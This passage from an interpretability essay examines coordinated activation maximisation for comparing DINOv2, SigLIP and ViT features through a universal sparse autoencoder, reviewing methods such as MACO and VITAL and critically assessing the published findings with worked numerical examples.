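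If one model's responses are on a larger scale, the sum favours that model and the minimum favours the other. Dividing each model's response by the highest response found by a separate search on that model removes this effect and brings back (0.894, 0.447). USAE training standardises the models' activations, but this doesn't guarantee that latent *k* can reach the same maximum in each model. It therefore seems sensible to run the separate searches first, even if the aim is a joint image.

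In real networks, the sum can also favour an image that excites only one of the models. For example, an image with responses of 10 and 0 has a higher sum than one with responses of 4 and 4. The minimum favours the second image, but it is harder to optimise because at each step the gradient comes only from the model with the lowest response. If latent *k* is inactive in that model, the gradient is zero and the search stalls, so a search for the highest minimum would probably have to use raw scores.

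The minimum corresponds closely to co-firing, the paper's measure of whether models use a latent together. Thasarathan and colleagues count a co-fire when the smallest of the models' values for latent *k* at a patch exceeds a threshold. To search for the strongest co-fire, we would have to take the minimum at each patch before combining the patches. Suppose again that latent *k* stands for grass in one model and for cars in another. A picture with a lawn on the left and a car on the right could produce a high value somewhere in each model, so if we combined the patches first, the mismatched latent would look like a shared feature. Taking the minimum first gives a low score, since no patch contains both. However, attention can carry information about the car into the lawn patches, so the search might still find an image that gives a mismatched latent a high score.

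To find what separates the models, one would need a search that raises the response in one model while holding it down in another.

### What several models added in Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimised a single image through several models in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, but their aim was to generate good pictures from a text prompt without training a generator. They used three versions of CLIP, one from OpenAI and two OpenCLIP models trained on different datasets.

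Fort and Whitaker used a phrase as the target, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". A model's score was the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors, which is their dot product after scaling each to length 1. At each of 100 steps, they made 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image and averaged the gradients over the three models. Averaging instead of adding only changes the step size, so this method is the sum version above with a phrase, instead of a latent number, as the common target.

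They found that using three models improved the images only "marginally" and that one was sufficient. They credit most of the improvement over plain pixel optimisation to building the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. In their comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding both the random copies and the three models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and the complete method gave a recognisable scene. Because the random copies and the extra models were added in the same step, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra models contributed.

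This is some evidence against expecting a joint image to look natural just because several models respond to it. Fort and Whitaker also cite earlier work that made adversarial images that transfer to other companies' models, so a pattern that excites several models can still be meaningless to people. However, their three models shared an architecture (a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches) and a kind of training. DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT differ much more, so a pattern that exploits a quirk of one may be less likely to work on the others, though that would have to be tested.

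Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures mainly by how they looked. They didn't compare the three models' responses to the joint image, which we would need to judge how well it represents each model. They found some CLIP models "particularly bad at being turned into generators", for no obvious reason. If the same is true of vision models more generally, one model's image for a latent could look worse than another's even though both detect the feature equally well.

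### Images that share some of their parameters

Between separate images and a single image, there is a compromise in which each model has its own image but the images have a common part. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* introduced this for a single network, to show a gradual change from one neuron's preferred image to another's. Each image in the series is

image *i* = σ(unique part *i* + shared part)

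where σ is a function that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution than the unique parts. Gradient ascent updates the shared part with the gradients from all the images, and each unique part with the gradient from its own image. For coordinated activation maximisation, we would use one image per model instead of one per step in the series, which nobody is known to have tried.

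The unique parts can still produce any combination of images, so the best possible set of images is the same as for separate searches. Coordination changes which peak each search is likely to reach. The article illustrates this with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that each minimise (*z*² − 1)². Both 1 and −1 are perfect solutions, and separate searches from random starting points end with opposite signs as often as with the same sign.

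An example with two numbers, *x* = 0.3 and *y* = −0.1, shows how sharing helps. Gradient descent moves each number *z* in proportion to 4*z*(1 − *z*²), which is about 1.09 for *x* and −0.40 for *y*. On their own, *x* rises to 1 and *y* falls to −1. If we add a shared number to both, it moves by the sum of these two amounts, which is about 0.70 before rounding. This makes *x* move by 1.79 and *y* by 0.30, so *y* now rises too. If the steps are small, *y* crosses zero and both numbers end at 1.

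Sharing parameters between the images could make an eye appear in the same place in each model's image, which would make the remaining differences easier to see. But it also makes the images more alike for reasons unrelated to the models. If several images activate each model's latent equally well, for instance a dog's head or a patch of fur, sharing parameters will tend to select the same one for every model. A viewer would see a dog's head for every model and might not suspect that separate searches would have produced a mixture of heads and fur.

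In the two-pixel example, sharing parameters makes no difference if the search runs for long enough. Each model's response has only one peak, so the results are still (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The same article mentions another way to align images, penalising the differences between them, which does change the result. If we subtract a quarter of the squared distance between the two images from the sum of the responses, the best images are about (0.77, 0.64) for A and (0.97, 0.23) for B. Each model's response falls only from 1 to about 0.97, while the distance between the images falls by about half. With heavier penalties, both images approach (0.894, 0.447), the single image we found for the sum.

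## Why does plain optimisation produce noise, and what do the remedies add?

A search without a regulariser tends to end in noise. *Feature Visualization* describes images full of high-frequency patterns (detail that changes from one pixel to the next), to which the network responds strongly. A long search may also bring out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the noise dominates, and carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which optimises inputs for sparse autoencoder latents in an image generator, uses four techniques to suppress similar noise.

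Any remedy for the noise adds a preference for certain images that doesn't come from the model. If we apply the same preference to several models, their images may look alike for that reason alone.

### Where the noise comes from

Plain optimisation produces noise partly because images have so many pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large effect. For example, a unit's response might be a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 scattered at random. Changing every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the response, which most people wouldn't notice, raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Changing the 768 numbers in one 16 by 16 patch by 0.5 each would be obvious, but it raises the response by at most 3.84. The best small change follows the signs of the weights, so it looks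 like noise. Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums for small enough changes.

Convolutional networks also produce regular patterns because of the way they shrink an image. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces these patterns to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under the filter twice and pixel 4 only once. If all the weights are equal, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern. Odena and colleagues also suspect that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, causes a less organised kind of noise.

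The three vision transformers in the published comparison cut the image into patches that don't overlap, so the first layer uses every pixel exactly once and uneven overlap can't cause a checkerboard there. However, each model applies the same weights to every patch, so its gradient may have a pattern that repeats every 14 pixels in DINOv2 and every 16 in SigLIP and the ViT. This is an inference from the architecture, but if it's right, the images could differ in grain for reasons unrelated to the feature.

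### Noise that means something to the model

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although people see little or no difference. A common way to make one is to start from a photograph and use gradient ascent to change it, as in activation maximisation, while keeping the result close to the original.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the patterns that fool a model are "non-robust features", which help to predict the correct label in real data but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises the 2019 paper's two main experiments. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural photographs well. When the researchers removed non-robust features from the training images, the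 resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

This view would explain why adversarial images often transfer between models, since both models may have learned the same brittle pattern. Two vision models could then share a feature that looks like noise to us.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes this interpretation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a position in between, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns people recognise, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. An adversarial texture in an optimised image might therefore be related to the feature we were looking for, but we can't tell by eye.

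The noise also depends on how the model was trained. In adversarial training, a model learns from images altered to mislead it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that high-frequency patterns are less common in images optimised for such models. DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT were not trained this way, so the noise has to be reduced during optimisation, which changes the image but not the model's sensitivity to the noise.

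### Penalties, shifts, waves and generators

The most direct remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 it is 3, and for 0, 0, 1, 1 it is only 1, so the penalty favours the second row. But a flat row has a total variation of 0, so the penalty also penalises real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, helps somewhat. Flovik combined total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and with random transformations of the image.

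Random transformations favour patterns that still excite the model after a small shift, rotation or change of size. If a pattern of alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts by one pixel, light and dark swap places. A unit that responded with +1 might now respond with −1, for an average of 0. The same shift hardly changes a wave 64 pixels long. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and then further shifts of up to 8 pixels. If a unit depends on precise position or orientation, the optimised image may not show this.

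Recent work still uses these methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that plain optimisation towards a direction in a model's activations often produced artefacts like those in adversarial examples, and used random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports that plain optimisation also produces images without a consistent overall structure.

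Fourier parameterisation changes the numbers that gradient ascent works on. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, with different lengths and orientations, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. The search can then adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and it can take larger steps for the long ones:

x = F⁻¹(**w** ⊙ **z**)

Here **z** holds the numbers being optimised, **w** holds a fixed scaling factor for each wave, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. If a long wave has a factor of 10 and a short one has a factor of 1, the long wave grows 100 times as fast in plain gradient ascent for the same gradient, because the factor applies once in the gradient for **z** and again in turning **z** into the wave. The scaling doesn't change the best possible image, but it will probably change which image the search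 reaches. Short waves can still build up if their gradients consistently point the same way.

Short waves build up in the images made from large modern models. Fel and colleagues used this method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ViT, then averaged the strength of each wave across the images. The images had far more energy in the short waves than ImageNet photographs do. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and they write that adding more random transformations doesn't solve the problem.

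A stronger remedy is to produce the picture with a trained image generator and search only over the generator's inputs. This gives the most realistic results, but we can't easily tell which parts come from the model under study and which from the generator. This would be a serious problem when comparing two models, because a generator trained on photographs of birds in grass might add grass to both images even if only one model responds to it.

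### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

The published coordinated images use MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation). This method separates each wave into a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed and changes only the phases during the search.

A row of four pixels is enough to show what this allows. The first row below has a bright pixel at one end, and the second has three pixels of medium brightness followed by a dark one (negative numbers mean darker than average):

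| Component | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Wave four pixels long | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Wave two pixels long | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Sum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

Both rows contain the same waves at the same strengths, and only the longer wave has moved, by one pixel, a quarter of its length. A full-size image has tens of thousands of waves to move, so a search over phases can produce very different pictures. Fel and colleagues optimised phase because psychophysics experiments suggest that people are more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude.

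The method works as follows:

1. Take a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and calculate the average magnitude of each wave. This gives a list of magnitudes, **r**, which can be reused for every search.
2. Choose starting values for the phases, **φ**.
3. Build an image from **r** and **φ**.
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, cut out random crops and resize them to the model's input size. A crop covers about 25% of the image on average.
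5. Run the model on the crops and calculate how the target response would change with each phase.
6. Adjust the phases to raise the response, and return to step 3. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

In symbols, the search is for

**φ**\* = arg max E[L(τ(F⁻¹(**r**e^(i**φ**))))], where **r** = E[|F(x)|]

L is the response being maximised and τ is a random combination of noise and cropping. The first E averages over such combinations, and the second averages over photographs x. The finished image is F⁻¹(**r**e^(i**φ**\*)).

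MACO has no penalty term. Thasarathan and colleagues write their objective in a general form that includes a penalty, λR(x). If they used MACO unchanged, its fixed magnitudes replaced the penalty and λ had no role.

MACO can also produce a transparency map, which hides parts of the image that mattered little. The program has to calculate the gradient for the pixels before it can calculate the gradient for the phases. MACO averages these pixel gradients over the whole search. Areas with large average gradients stay visible, and the rest fade out.

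The map is useful because a MACO image can't leave its background empty. The fixed magnitudes require a certain amount of fine detail in the image, whether or not the feature needs it. For example, Thasarathan and colleagues list "blue" among their shared concepts, but MACO can't produce a plain blue field, which would be a natural image for that concept.

### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on two vision transformer classifiers (ViT and FlexiViT) and a convolutional one (ResNetV2). They made images for 500 ImageNet classes and compared them with images from the older Fourier method on three measures. The plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the whole collection of images with a collection of photographs. Lower is better for both. The third measure is how often six other classifiers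 chose the intended class when given the images.

| Model | Method | Plausibility | FID | Accuracy of six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 64–96% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.3 | 25–61% |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 48–84% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.8 | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 82–97% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.2 | 20–64% |

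MACO does better throughout, though the gains in FID are small.

The more natural images excite the model less. On FlexiViT, the complete method reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the transparency map, the crops and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but FID worsened from 211 to 325. A MACO image is therefore best understood as one that excites the model strongly compared with other images of a certain kind. The model would respond more strongly to images that look worse to people.

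In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues tested whether optimised images help people predict a model's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which copy excited a class unit more. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images, shown without a transparency map, as with no images. Images from the older Fourier method gave no significant improvement over no images. Adding the transparency map made no significant difference to MACO's results. Participants found the ViT harder to predict than either of two convolutional networks.

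These were units for named classes, which are easier to recognise than an arbitrary latent. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that images may need to depart from natural magnitudes to show some of what a model has learned.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses MACO to make images for groups of neurons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls MACO "probably" the latest addition to the field's methods, although a newer one already existed by then.

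### VITAL: matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, instead of maximising the response. To visualise a class, it uses 50 random photographs of that class for comparison. For a neuron inside the network, it uses the patches of photographs that excite the neuron most.

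VITAL compares activations by rank. Suppose one channel has the values 5, 0, 4 and 6 at four positions in the synthetic image, which sort to 0, 4, 5 and 6. If the sorted values for the reference photographs average 0, 1, 1 and 6, the differences are 0, 3, 4 and 0, and the mean squared error is 25/4 = 6.25. Gradient descent then lowers the 4 and the 5 and leaves the 6 unchanged, whereas maximising the average response would raise all four values. VITAL thus penalises images that repeat the same pattern everywhere, unless the photographs do so too.

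For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. Their example is a neuron for birds' beaks. Many photographs of birds contain grass, so matching the activations alone would put grass into the image even if grass doesn't affect the neuron.

VITAL was tested on five classifiers trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of results show how often the classifier assigned a generated image to its intended class. The other columns show how often a separate CLIP model did so, including for real photographs.

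| Model | MACO, own classifier | VITAL, own classifier | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1% | 99.97% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

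The figures for MACO are surprisingly low. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82–97% of the images made for ResNetV2, yet here ResNet50 recognises only 29% of the images made for it. The two teams used different network versions, optimisers and image sizes, and one or more of these may explain the gap. Image size clearly affects accuracy. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images at 1,024 pixels instead of 224, they found the images easier to read, but ResNet50's accuracy fell to 2.1%.

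They also compared the optimised images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 neurons inside ResNet50. The MACO images activated the neurons less than those photographs did on average, while the VITAL images activated them slightly more.

In the main human study, with 58 participants, VITAL did best on all three tasks: rating how well an image fits a class name, rating how well it fits photographs that excite a neuron, and describing an image freely. The second task probably favours VITAL, which builds its images from the statistics of such photographs. A smaller study, with 42 participants, followed Fel and colleagues' covered-photograph test. Participants chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and 93% with MACO for four class neurons, and 95% and 89% for nine neurons inside the network. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table, so people may learn more from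 MACO images than the classifiers' accuracy on them suggests.

VITAL's images depend heavily on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while that of ResNet50, the model under study, stayed above 99.9%. The generated images had changed considerably, with almost no effect on how ResNet50 classified them.

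We know of no coordinated comparison that has used VITAL. If we gave it the same photographs for DINOv2 and SigLIP, both images would take their content from them, which might make the models look more alike than they are. If we instead gave it, for each model, the photographs that most strongly activate the feature in that model, the images would mostly repeat what those photographs already show.

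### Likeness that comes from the constraint

The two invented models from the previous section show how a constraint can hide a difference between models. Model A's response was 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and model B's was x₁, so their best images were (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). If a strict smoothness rule requires both pixels to be equal, the best image for both models is (0.707, 0.707), even though model B still ignores the second pixel.

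The same rule also affects the two models unequally, lowering model A's response from 1 to 0.99 and model B's to 0.71. If we compared the models by these responses, we might conclude that the feature is weaker in model B, when the rule has only excluded the images that activate it most strongly there.

MACO's constraint is much looser than this. If the searches for DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT all use the same **r**, the three images contain every wave at the same strength. They therefore have the same overall contrast and, treating opposite edges of the image as joined, the same average correlation between pixels any given distance apart. (Adjusting the pixel values afterwards to fit the displayable range can change this slightly.) So we can't infer anything about the models from a natural balance of coarse and fine detail in all three images. Any likeness or difference worth interpreting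 would have to be in the position of the edges and the shapes they form, which the phases still determine.

Cropping can also make the two models' images look alike. The search looks for images whose crops strongly activate the model, and each crop covers only about a quarter of the image, so the search tends to produce patterns that occur all over the image. Görgün and colleagues describe MACO's images as highly repetitive. Two models might therefore both appear to respond to a repeating texture when one instance of the pattern would have been enough for each.

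Differences between the images need the same caution, because the results above suggest that MACO doesn't suit all architectures equally. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, each of the six other classifiers recognised fewer of the images made for the ViT than of those made for FlexiViT or ResNetV2. Görgün and colleagues found that ViT-L-16 recognised 44% of its own MACO images and ViT-L-32 only 25%, though their designs differ mainly in patch size. The order was reversed for CLIP, which recognised 4% of the images for ViT-L-16 and 18% of those for ViT-L-32. The CLIP model used 32-pixel patches, as ViT-L-32 does, which may or may not explain the reversal.

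Tuning the method for each model doesn't remove the problem, because the settings then become another source of differences, as with Horama. Görgün and colleagues had to weight the layers differently for different architectures, giving the final block 100 times the usual weight in DenseNet121 and a tenth of it in ViT-L-32. If DINOv2's image for a latent were crisp and SigLIP's cluttered, we would need controls, such as images for unrelated latents made with the same settings, before concluding that the feature is clearer in DINOv2.

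## What did the published comparison of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT show?

Thasarathan and colleagues present coordinated images for eight shared features. Their overview figure shows curves, animal haunches and faces in crowds. The main comparison shows curves again, along with crosses, brown grass, round objects, objects seen from above and keypads. They set the optimised images beside natural exemplars with heatmaps, in which brighter green means the latent is more active at that patch. The exemplars are photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which they did not use to train the USAE.

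Eight features are a small sample of 6,144 latents. The paper says only that the selection covers a broad range, and mentions that a small percentage of latents made no sense to the authors. The images show that the method can produce readable results for shared features, but not how often it does.

Thasarathan and colleagues consider the images plausible for all the models and read two differences from them. They also describe latents that are active almost entirely in one model. Some of these observations come from optimised images and others from photographs:

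| Observation | Evidence from photographs | Evidence from optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 favours larger patterns | Stronger response to "curves", especially large ones | Low- and mid-level patterns appear at a much larger scale |
| Birds affect "brown grass" in some models | Heatmaps mark the grass | Some models' images include birds |
| Only DINOv2 has certain latents for perspective, depth and corners | Nine latents, named from the photographs that activate them | None reported |
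| Only SigLIP has certain latents that join objects and print | Three latents, for stars, music and the letter C | Images contain both objects and printed text |

All of these are judgements by eye. The paper and its appendix report no measured distance between the images, no study of how other people interpret them and no repeated searches from different seeds. The numerical results, such as how often the models use a latent together, all come from photographs.

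### Larger patterns in DINOv2's images

The claim about scale covers the left two columns of the main figure, which probably show curves, crosses, brown grass and round objects. If chance decided which model had the largest pattern for each feature, DINOv2 would come first in all four once in 81 times. But nobody predicted this result in advance, and readers would have been just as interested if SigLIP had always had the largest patterns or the ViT the smallest. The chance that some model would always have the largest pattern, or always the smallest, is about 7%. Luck is therefore possible but not very likely, and the bigger worry is that something in the procedure affects every DINOv2 image in the same way. The explanations that follow are inferences from the method, and nobody is known to have tested them.

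Patch size alone would seem to have the opposite effect. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide and the other models' are 16. If a curve had to span four patches to excite the latent, it would be 56 pixels wide in DINOv2 and 64 in the others, so DINOv2's patterns would be slightly smaller.

Interpolation is a better candidate, because the USAE receives blends of neighbouring vectors from DINOv2 but not from the other two models. Suppose a latent has a raw score of 8 at one patch and 0 at the patches around it. A blend halfway between that patch and its neighbour scores 4, and a blend at the corner where four patches meet scores 2. If all four patches score 8, so does the blend. The search therefore gains more from a pattern that covers several neighbouring patches, but only in DINOv2.

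Image size could matter too. A curve 56 pixels wide fills a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel input. If DINOv2 ran on 448-pixel inputs, the same curve would fill only an eighth and look smaller. Larger crops would have the opposite effect. MACO's crops cover about a quarter of the image's area, or half its width, so a curve that fills a quarter of a crop's width fills an eighth of the finished image's width. If one model's crops covered the whole image, its curves would look twice as large. Crop size can't explain a difference between the models if all three searches used the same crops, which seems likely but isn't stated.

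The difference may also be real. DINOv2 was trained partly by matching different crops of the same photograph, and an object can fill one crop but only a corner of another. This might make the model less sensitive to scale, but it wouldn't necessarily make it respond more strongly to large patterns. If a latent responded equally to small and large curves, the search would determine their size in the optimised image.

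Thasarathan and colleagues also have some support from the overview figure, which they cite for their observation that DINOv2 responds more strongly to "curves" than the other models do, particularly to large ones. They seem to mean the heatmaps. If so, the observation is evidence against explanations based on crops, because the heatmaps don't depend on the search. It doesn't rule against interpolation, which affects DINOv2's vectors for photographs in the same way. The particularly strong response to large curves is more informative than the overall strength, since one model's latent may take larger values than another's.

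We could test the interpolation explanation by shrinking DINOv2's inputs to 196 by 196 pixels, so that its patches form the same 14 by 14 grid as the other models' and need no interpolation. We could then retrain the USAE on the resulting vectors and see whether DINOv2's patterns are still larger.

### Birds in the brown grass

For "brown grass", the photographs and the optimised images don't seem to match. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to an influence of animals on the latent. They don't say which models' images include birds.

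One version of this is a mixed latent, which responds to both birds and grass. We would then expect the heatmaps to mark birds in at least some photographs without grass, such as one of a gull over the sea. The published exemplars may not include such a photograph, particularly if they are the ones that activate the latent most, since those would probably contain a lot of grass.

Alternatively, the latent may respond to grass patches, but more strongly when a bird is nearby. ImageNet has many photographs of birds, often standing in grass, and attention can carry information about the bird into the vectors for the grass around it. Suppose the latent has a value of 2 at a patch of plain grass and 3 at the same patch with a bird next to it. The heatmap would mark the grass in both cases, and the search would add a bird because that raises the values at the surrounding patches. The heatmaps and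 the optimised images would then be consistent, since a heatmap shows where a latent is active, which may not be where the pixels causing that activity are.

The search itself could also produce the birds. Since a MACO image can't have a plain background, some of the detail in the field might form a shape that people see as a bird, even if it barely increases the latent's activation. In that case, the birds might disappear with another seed.

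The paper doesn't include a test to distinguish these explanations, but we could do so by editing pictures. If painting over the bird in an optimised image left the latent's value unchanged, the search would be the likely cause. If the value fell, we could take photographs of birds in grass and remove either the bird or the grass. A mixed latent should stay active at the bird when the grass is gone, while a grass latent that depends on its surroundings should not. We would have to test the edited pictures on each model, since the explanation may differ between them.

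### Latents that mostly belong to one model

To find latents specific to one model, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often each latent's value exceeds a threshold in each model. They then calculate the firing entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of the total count. If the shares are equal, H is 1. If two models have half each and the third has none, H is about 0.63. Shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give about 0.10. Few latents in the USAE have an entropy below 0.2.

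Thasarathan and colleagues describe seven of DINOv2's low-entropy latents. Two are active for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, one in scenes viewed at an angle from the left and the other in scenes viewed from the right. Two more concern depth, with one active for groups of objects at different distances and the other for backgrounds that slope uphill. The last three are active at the top face of a box, the corners of box-like objects and the brim of a dome.

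They attribute these latents to DINOv2's training. They argue that matching different views and crops and predicting hidden patches both reward the model for keeping track of geometry. This is plausible, but they didn't compare DINOv2 with a version trained differently. They also take the latents for angled scenes as a sign of "view invariance", which is an odd description because a latent that is active for left-hand views but not right-hand ones depends on the viewpoint. Mirroring the photographs would be an easy way to test this, since it should swap the two latents' responses.

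Low entropy also doesn't show that SigLIP and the ViT lack these features. The two models may represent a vanishing point with several other latents, or in a part of their activations that the USAE reconstructs poorly. We could check this by trying to predict DINOv2's latent from all of SigLIP's activations, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do for their concepts.

SigLIP's examples involve printed text. Latent 5718 is active for star shapes and for the word "star", or some of its letters, on a bottle cap and a sign. Latent 2898 is active for musical instruments and written musical notes, and latent 923 for the letter C. (The figure's caption gives different numbers, but the labels inside the figure agree with the text.) Thasarathan and colleagues report that the optimised images for all three contain both the physical thing and printed text. They expected something like this because SigLIP learned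 to match images with texts, although the USAE never received activations from SigLIP's text encoder.

The star is the most convincing of the three. A letter C is already print, so it's unclear what its physical counterpart would be, and musical notes are symbols that often appear near instruments. For the star, the photographs and the optimised images agree, so the connection is less likely to be an artefact of the search.

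The latent might also respond to a style of logo, since logos often combine a star with lettering. Or the USAE might have merged two SigLIP features, one for the shape and one for the letters, into a single latent. An optimised image containing both would fit either explanation, because the search can put a star in some patches and letters in others and increase the activation with each. If SigLIP's optimised images tend to contain letter-like marks whatever the latent, the print in these three is weak evidence about what this latent responds to. Optimising images for unrelated SigLIP latents would test this.

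These latents also aren't the kind that coordinated activation maximisation is designed to compare. DINOv2 and the ViT hardly use latent 5718, so an image optimised for it in either model wouldn't show how that model represents stars.

### An independent check on the SigLIP finding

In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) looked for features that models trained on images and text share with each other but not with other vision models. They used only photographs and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, so their results don't depend on a USAE or on image synthesis.

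They started from 8,192 features of CLIP's image encoder. For each one, they found the most strongly correlated feature in every other model over about 118,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They then scored it as

S × [(lowest correlation in group G)² − (highest correlation in group H)²]

where S is the feature's total activation over the photographs. Group G contained SigLIP2 (SigLIP's successor), DFN (another model of the CLIP type) and a second autoencoder trained on the same CLIP model from a different seed. Group H contained DINOv2, a ViT trained on a larger version of ImageNet and a third vision model, MambaVision. If S is 100, the lowest correlation in G is 0.6 and the highest in H is 0.3, the score is 100 × (0.36 − 0.09) = 27.

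Cornet and colleagues inspected the 81 highest-scoring features. Some were active for children of a certain age, pets in unusual situations such as wearing a tie, or different objects from the same room. Others were active for trains of every kind, old photographs, or animals and foods from one region. One was active for horses, skis, bicycles and surfboards, which look very different but are all things people ride.

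They then replaced group G with two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, which processed the photographs' captions. Of the 81 features that now scored highest, 16 were also in the first list. Two random lists of this length would have about one feature in common. But some overlap would be likely anyway, because both scores use the same S and the same group H.

This supports the idea that training on images and text produces features with no close match in DINOv2 or a ViT. The averages for the final layer, which the USAE also uses, support this too. In that layer, the average best correlation for a CLIP feature, weighted by S, was 0.278 with SigLIP2 and 0.208 with DINOv2. Over all layers, it was 0.446 with SigLIP2 and 0.486 with DINOv2, so the similarity between the two image-text models seems to be concentrated near the output.

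The comparison gives much less support to the specific claim about print. None of the groups that Cornet and colleagues describe joins an object to its written name. They call a feature textual when it follows an association found in language, such as the verb "to ride", whereas the star latent is active for letters visible in the picture. Their method could easily have missed a latent like that, because they compared one vector per image, in which a word on a bottle cap may count for little, and looked only at the top 1% of CLIP's features. A closer test would show SigLIP the word "star" without the shape and the shape without the word, and compare its responses with those to other words in the same lettering.

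## Does the same latent mean the same thing in each model?

When a latent's images differ between models, the cause may be a matching error. Most people would suspect an error if the images showed grass in one model and cars in the other, as in the earlier example. They might not if the latent stood for dry grass in one model and birds standing in dry grass in the other, because the images would look like two views of the same feature. A matching error could also explain the birds in some models' images for "brown grass".

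Optimised images can't show whether a latent means the same thing in each model, because how we should interpret the images depends on whether it does. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore test for a match using photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

### Can one model's code reconstruct another model's activations?

If SigLIP's code for a photograph lists features that DINOv2 also has, DINOv2's decoder should turn that code into something close to DINOv2's real activations. The usual score for this is the coefficient of determination:

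R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

where A holds the real activations, Â the reconstructed ones and Ā the average of the real ones. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Suppose a unit in DINOv2 has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four patches. Their mean is 4, and the squared differences from it add up to 20. If SigLIP's code decodes to 2, 3, 5 and 6, the squared errors add up to 2 and R² is 0.9. If it decodes to 7, 5, 3 and 1, the squared errors add up to 80 and R² is −3, far worse than guessing the mean.

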